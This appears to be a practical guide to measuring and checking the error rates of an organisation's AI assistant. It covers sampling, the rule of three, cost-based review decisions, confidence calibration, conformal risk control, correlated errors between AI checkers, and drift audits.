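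A useful entry in the map describes one kind of output that somebody could mark right or wrong, such as an answer about how much notice a contract requires. "Human resources" and "answering staff questions" are too broad. The same assistant may be almost always right about how to reset a password and often wrong about parental leave.

Each entry also needs the location of the deciding fact, from stable public knowledge to something only one manager knows, and a person who can look it up:

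| Output | Where the deciding fact lies | Who can mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an attached report | The attachment | Anyone who reads the report |
| Answer about staff leave | The current policy in the document store | An HR adviser |
| Count of active customers | The finance team's definition of "active" | An analyst in that team |
| Clause in a supplier contract | The draft, and terms agreed by phone | The lawyer who negotiated it |

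Finding the right person to mark an output may take the most work. If nobody can mark a task's outputs, the organisation can't measure the task's error rate, and the map should record this. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, suggests documenting risks that an organisation can't measure and explaining why.

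### Grading a random sample

The firm then draws a random sample of outputs from real use and has reviewers mark them. Complaints and memorable failures can't replace this sample, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. NIST warns against judging a system from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

If the software gives a confidence score, graders shouldn't see it, because a high score may make them less careful. Suppose 10 of 100 high-confidence outputs are wrong, and 20 of 100 low-confidence ones. If graders catch only half of the high-confidence errors but all of the low-confidence ones, they will report 5 errors against 20. Low-confidence outputs will then appear four times as likely to be wrong, when they are really twice as likely, and the firm may stop checking high-confidence outputs because its graders missed half the errors in them.

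Graders need at least three marks: right, wrong and abstained. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers recommend comparing the totals for each mark with the scoring rules before any analysis. If an assistant often asks for more information but the "abstained" column is almost empty, the graders have probably marked those requests as wrong too.

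### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the graders find no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors occur independently, the chance of $n$ right outputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

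If a firm checks 100 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. For an assistant that produces 2,000 such outputs a month, that would mean 60 wrong ones. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the firm needs to check 300 outputs and find no errors.

However, the limit isn't an estimate of the error rate. Thirty clean outputs give a limit of 10%, but they aren't evidence that one output in ten is wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an event nobody has observed seem more common than it is.

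The rule also assumes that graders catch every error. If they catch a share $g$, the limit rises to about $3/(gn)$, which is 1.25% for 300 clean outputs and graders who catch 80% of errors. Repeated questions also weaken the evidence. If the 300 outputs answer the same 20 questions, and the model gives the same answer to each question every time, the firm has closer to 20 observations and a limit of around 15%.

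One error in 300 outputs raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. It is safer to fix the sample size beforehand, because adding outputs to the sample until the limit falls below the firm's target makes the result look better than it should.

### Splitting the error rate by context

An average can hide a small group of requests that causes most of the errors. Suppose a sample shows an error rate of 4%. For nine-tenths of the requests the model had all the context it needed and was wrong 1% of the time. For the rest it lacked something and was wrong 31% of the time:

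$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 31\% = 0.9\% + 3.1\% = 4\%.$$

If reviewers checked only the tenth with missing context, their checks would cover 3.1 of every 4 errors, or 78%, compared with 10% for a random tenth. If they caught and corrected 80% of the errors in the missing-context tenth, they would remove about 62% of all errors and bring the error rate down to 1.5%.

This works only if the firm can recognise the risky group before anyone checks the outputs. Software can log whether an employee attached a contract or whether the search found a current policy, but not a promise that a manager never wrote down. An AI model could label requests that lack context, and the labelling model in Joren and colleagues' study of retrieval was 93% accurate. If it were 93% accurate on both groups here, reviewers would check about 16% of outputs and see 74% of the errors. But these labels would miss requests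 answered from an outdated contract.

Each group needs a large enough sample, since the rule of three applies to each separately. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 requests with missing context. The firm would do better to grade 150 from each group and then weight the two error rates by 0.9 and 0.1 to get the overall rate. A simple average would give 16%, four times the true figure.

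The firm should also choose the groups before it sees the results. If the true error rate were 4% everywhere and the firm divided 300 outputs into 20 groups of 15, two or three groups would probably contain at least two errors by chance, and so appear to have an error rate of 13% or more.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the cost of errors

Let $e$ be the error rate, $L$ the average loss from a wrong output that gets through, $d$ the reviewers' detection rate and $c$ the cost of a check. Checking pays when

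$$e \times L \times d > c.$$

| Output | Error rate | Loss per error | Detection rate | Loss avoided per check | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2% | $50 | 0.8 | $0.80 | $4 |
| Staff policy answer | 12% | $200 | 0.9 | $21.60 | $6 |
| Contract clause | 1% | $100,000 | 0.7 | $700 | $60 |

The firm should check the policy answers and the clauses but not the summaries. Checking the clauses is worth by far the most, even though they have the lowest error rate of the three.

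The break-even error rate, $c/(Ld)$, is 10% for the summaries, 3.3% for the policy answers and 0.086% for the clauses. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below break-even would take a sample of 30 summaries, 90 policy answers or 3,500 clauses with no errors. A firm that drafts 200 clauses a year would need more than 17 years to collect that many, so no realistic sample can justify dropping the check on outputs like these.

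After a lawyer's check, each clause still carries an expected loss of $300. If a second lawyer caught 70% of what the first missed, the second check would cost $60 and save another $210. The 70% rate is optimistic, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and the second lawyer may read less carefully after seeing the first one's approval.

Reviewers can also spoil correct work. If a spoiled clause does as much harm as one the model got wrong, the first check is no longer worthwhile once the lawyer spoils more than about 0.65% of the correct clauses, or roughly one in 150. Because this threshold is so low, it is worth measuring how often the lawyer spoils correct clauses before assuming that a check on a high-stakes task helps.

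The cost rule works better when applied to each context group than to the average. Suppose the search finds a current document for 80% of the policy questions, and the model gets 3% of those wrong and 48% of the rest, so the average error rate is still 12%. Checking an answer is worth $5.40 in the first group, slightly less than the check costs, and $86.40 in the second. For every 100 answers, checking them all saves a net $1,560. Checking only the 20 without a document saves slightly more, $1,608, with a fifth of the work for reviewers.

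### Where the cost rule fails

Expected loss is a poor guide when the harm can't be undone. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, even if the larger loss would bankrupt the firm. It also lets savings on office work offset an injury to a patient. *Trusting AI*, a post on Seth's Blog, proposes a simpler test, which is to trust AI when its mistakes are easy to reverse or when a person can inspect the work first. The post also warns that people who see AI get things right tend to check less and start using it for tasks that meet neither condition. A firm can avoid this by listing irreversible tasks separately and requiring a check on them whatever their expected loss.

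The rule also adds up losses as if each error were separate. Suppose HR changes the leave policy but doesn't replace the old version in the document store. Every answer about leave could then be wrong until somebody notices. One employee's wrong entitlement is easy to correct, but 500 could lead to a legal dispute, so the total loss may grow faster than the number of errors. The year's average error rate might still look acceptable.

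Often nobody knows what an error would cost. The firm can then calculate the loss above which a check is worth its cost, which is $c/(ed)$. That is $250 for the summaries, about $56 for the policy answers and about $8,600 for the clauses. A manager who can't estimate the loss from a wrong clause may still be sure that it exceeds $8,600. Sullivan & Cromwell would struggle to estimate what it lost by having to apologise to the bankruptcy court, but the loss was surely greater than the cost of looking up the citations.

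### Testing whether the model's confidence helps

Reviewers would have less to read if a model's confidence showed which outputs were likely to be wrong, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to judge whether it does. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds that none reported calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper describes this as an illustration, not a full survey.

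An organisation can gauge a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, the confidence figure it outputs when prompted, or behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another, so the organisation has to test the one it plans to use.

A model can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If it states 88% confidence in every policy answer and is right 88% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show a reviewer which answers to check first. A model whose confidence is always 20 points too high still ranks its answers correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration in deployment. But ranking is enough for a firm that sets its cut-off from its own graded sample, because the firm can measure the error rate above any score,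 even if the scores are miscalibrated.

To see how well the ranking works, the firm sorts its graded outputs by confidence and tries different cut-offs. Reviewers check everything at or below the cut-off and the rest goes out unchecked. Coverage here is the share that goes out unchecked, and selective risk is the error rate within that share. A plot of one against the other is a *risk-coverage curve*. *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces the idea to classical work on systems that can reject a case when they are unsure. With 1,000 graded policy answers, 120 of them wrong, the curve might pass through these points:

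| Unchecked if confidence is above | Unchecked answers | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| 70% | 800 | 56 | 80% | 7% |
| 80% | 600 | 24 | 60% | 4% |
| 90% | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |
| 95% | 200 | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |

If confidence didn't help predict errors, selective risk would stay near 12% at every cut-off. Instead, it falls steeply and then rises slightly. The rise is based on five errors, so it could be chance, but high-confidence errors would also produce it. If the model wrongly answers "30 days" with high confidence because most contracts use that period, a stricter cut-off won't remove the error.

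The firm can use the cost rule to set the cut-off if it looks at each confidence band separately. Of the 200 answers with confidence between 80% and 90%, 16 are wrong. This 8% error rate is well above the break-even rate of 3.3%, so these answers are worth checking. Answers above 90% have an error rate of 2% and are not worth checking. The firm would therefore check the other 600 answers, which contain 112 of the 120 errors. A cut-off at 80% would leave 16 more errors unchecked in a band where checking is worth the cost, even though its overall selective risk of 4% might look acceptable.

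### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that works on the graded sample may do slightly worse on new outputs, because the firm chose it to suit that sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that adds a small margin to allow for this.

The firm first defines a loss that can only fall as the cut-off rises. A suitable one is 1 if an output is wrong and goes out unchecked, and 0 otherwise. If $k$ of the $n$ graded outputs have a loss of 1 at a given cut-off, and $\alpha$ is the highest average loss the firm will accept, it uses the lowest cut-off at which

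$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This is the general formula applied to a loss of 0 or 1. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next output as if it were an error. With 1,000 graded answers and a limit of 3%, $k$ can be at most 29. In the table, a cut-off of 70% lets 56 errors through, which is too many, while 80% lets 24 through and gives 25/1,001, or 2.5%. The lowest acceptable cut-off is between 70% and 80%, so 80% is a safe choice. With only 30 graded answers, even a sample with no errors gives 1/31, or 3.2%, which is above the limit, so the firm would have to check everything.

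Under the guarantee, at most 3% of *all* outputs should be both wrong and unchecked. The error rate among the unchecked outputs alone can be higher. At the 80% cut-off, 24 of the 600 unchecked answers are wrong, which is 4%.

The firm can't put selective risk into the formula instead, because selective risk can rise with the cut-off, as it does in the last row of the table. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by any amount when the loss can rise with the cut-off. Other methods deal with selective risk directly. One, from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), uses one set of examples to turn a model's stated confidence into a better-calibrated score, then sets a cut-off with a certified limit on the error rate among the answers it keeps.

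The guarantee also holds only on average over many samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a large minority of the splits must have exceeded the limit. A firm draws only one sample, so it may want to set a stricter limit than it needs.

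The most important assumption is that the graded outputs and the future ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information and the next case could just as well have come from the sample. This assumption fails when a new leave policy takes effect, or when a firm tests the assistant on simple questions and then gives it to the legal department. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable. But if the sample contains no questions about the new policy, the firm still has no evidence of how the model handles them.

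### How well confidence signals have worked

The wording of an answer is the easiest signal to use when deciding which answers to check, but it is a weak one. Based on figures from Sadi and colleagues, a firm that released only the unhedged answers would reduce its error rate only from 44% to 40%.

A model can also check its own answer and use the result as a confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared such self-checks with the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check worked better for a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence scores, the error rate was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with word probability. A firm willing to accept a 10% error rate could keep 46% of the answers using the self-check, but only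 1% using word probability.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, the same self-check reduced errors only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a score based on word probabilities reduced them to 37.5%. Results from an even smaller Qwen model varied with the prompt. These models are tiny by late-2026 standards, so the percentages matter less than the finding that a signal worked on one kind of question but was weak on another. This gives a firm strong reason to test confidence signals on its own tasks.

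Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an extra training stage consistently increased the share of questions that reasoning models could answer within a fixed error limit. Most firms buy access to a finished model and can't do this training themselves, but they can test whether a supplier's claims of more reliable confidence hold for their own documents.

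Checking whether repeated answers agree reduced errors in Kalai and colleagues' tests, but agreement can mislead when the model lacks the deciding fact. Suppose the model answers the notice question twice, independently, and each time gives "30" with a probability of 60%, "60" with 25% and "90" with 15%. The two answers match 44.5% of the time, and 81% of the matches are "30". At a firm with 90-day contracts, a single answer is right 15% of the time, but a matching pair is right only 5% of the time ($0.15^2/0.445$). Relying on matching answers therefore improves accuracy at firms with ordinary rules but reduces it at firms with unusual ones.

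### A second model as the checker

A second model can read far more than a person can, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random choices among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time.

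Some of that agreement is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Both studies are from 2025 and don't cover the newest models.

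In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded the same work as Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. One possible cause is that all the judges lacked the same context, because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models. The data weren't enough to distinguish this from other causes, such as shared training or overly literal reading.

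Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared the problems that AI reviewers reported in the same work. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of all the problems that either reported, while reviews by two different models shared 37–46%. If each review finds 60 problems, a second review by the same model would add about 19 new ones, and a review by a different model, with a 41% overlap, would add about 25. The comparison covers only the problems that reviewers reported, so it doesn't test whether models miss the same errors.

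An AI model that checks an answer should at least do so in a new conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

Giving an AI checker new information probably helps it catch errors caused by missing context more than using a new model does. Suppose 12 of every 100 policy answers are wrong, 4 because the model misread the policy and 8 because the search missed the current version. A checker given the same passages as the first model might catch 90% of the misreadings but only 10% of the search errors, or 37% of all the errors. A checker that looks up the current policy separately could catch most of both kinds. A firm should therefore test an AI checker as it would a human reviewer, by planting errors, including some caused by outdated or missing documents,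 and measuring the detection rate for each kind.

### Keeping the map up to date

The finished map might look like this:

| Output | Evidence | Check | What would trigger a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2% wrong, and a check costs more than it saves | None | A new model or prompt |
| Policy answer, current document found | 3% wrong, close to break-even | Sampled | Any change to the policies |
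| Policy answer, no document found | 48% wrong | Full, by an HR adviser | A change to the search or document store |
| Contract clause | 1% wrong, with a very large loss | Full, by a lawyer | A change of model, template or reviewer |

Every row, including those with no routine check, also needs a small random audit that covers even the outputs with the highest confidence scores. Without it, the firm may not learn that the AI has become unreliable on unchecked tasks or high-confidence outputs. User reports also help, but they cover only the errors that users notice.

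A small audit can catch a serious change. Suppose the firm grades 50 randomly chosen summaries a month and investigates if at least 4 are wrong. With the normal error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 10%, the audit would raise an alarm in 75% of months, and the chance of an alarm within two months would be about 94%. The audit would be much less likely to detect a rise to 4%, so the firm should also add up the results over a longer period.

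The firm needs to test again as soon as the model, prompt or data changes. It can start by rerunning its old sample of questions, which is quick because it already has an answer key, but someone has to update the key first. If the notice period has changed from 30 days to 90, a firm using the old key will mark the outdated answer as right. The firm also needs new questions to cover policies introduced since it drew the sample. If the firm uses a model through an online service, the supplier can update it without warning. The monthly audit is the main protection against such changes.

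### What official guidance recommends

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and says organisations may wish to allocate resources according to both. The cost rule follows the same principle. NIST also recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to actual use, and verifying the sources and citations in outputs before and after deployment. To monitor harmful content, it suggests that people label a sample of the system's live output, a method that also works for factual errors. The verification map applies these ideas to individual outputs and quantifies them.

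The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells public bodies to make sure that people validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Where a person can't review replies in time, as with a chatbot, it asks for human control at other stages, full testing before launch and regular checks of the live tool. It also recommends measuring accuracy and monitoring for drift, the gradual change in a system's performance. Its list of uses to avoid is based on stakes, so AI should not act alone where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, or the environment, even if it rarely errs.

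In the personal blog post *AI Output*, Hom (2026), an auditor at the insurer MetLife, also writes that how much to check "comes down to what's at stake". She quickly checks summaries of team discussions and carefully reviews anything that goes to a stakeholder or feeds into a key decision. Her post gives no error rates. She sometimes also compares the answers of several AI tools, but this can miss mistakes that the tools share.

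The staff policy answers are worth checking, even though an error loses only $200. At a 12% error rate, a $6 check would save an average of $21.60 per answer. A firm that chose what to check by stakes alone would probably miss this saving, because $200 looks minor next to a $100,000 contract error. Once the firm knows that most of the errors in policy answers occur when the search finds no current document, it can have an adviser answer those questions and let the assistant handle the rest.

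For the contract clauses, however, sorting by stakes gives the right result with much less work. The firm couldn't realistically grade enough clauses to show that they are safe to leave unchecked, so it can require a check from the start and instead grade medium-stakes tasks, where the error rate could change whether a check is needed.
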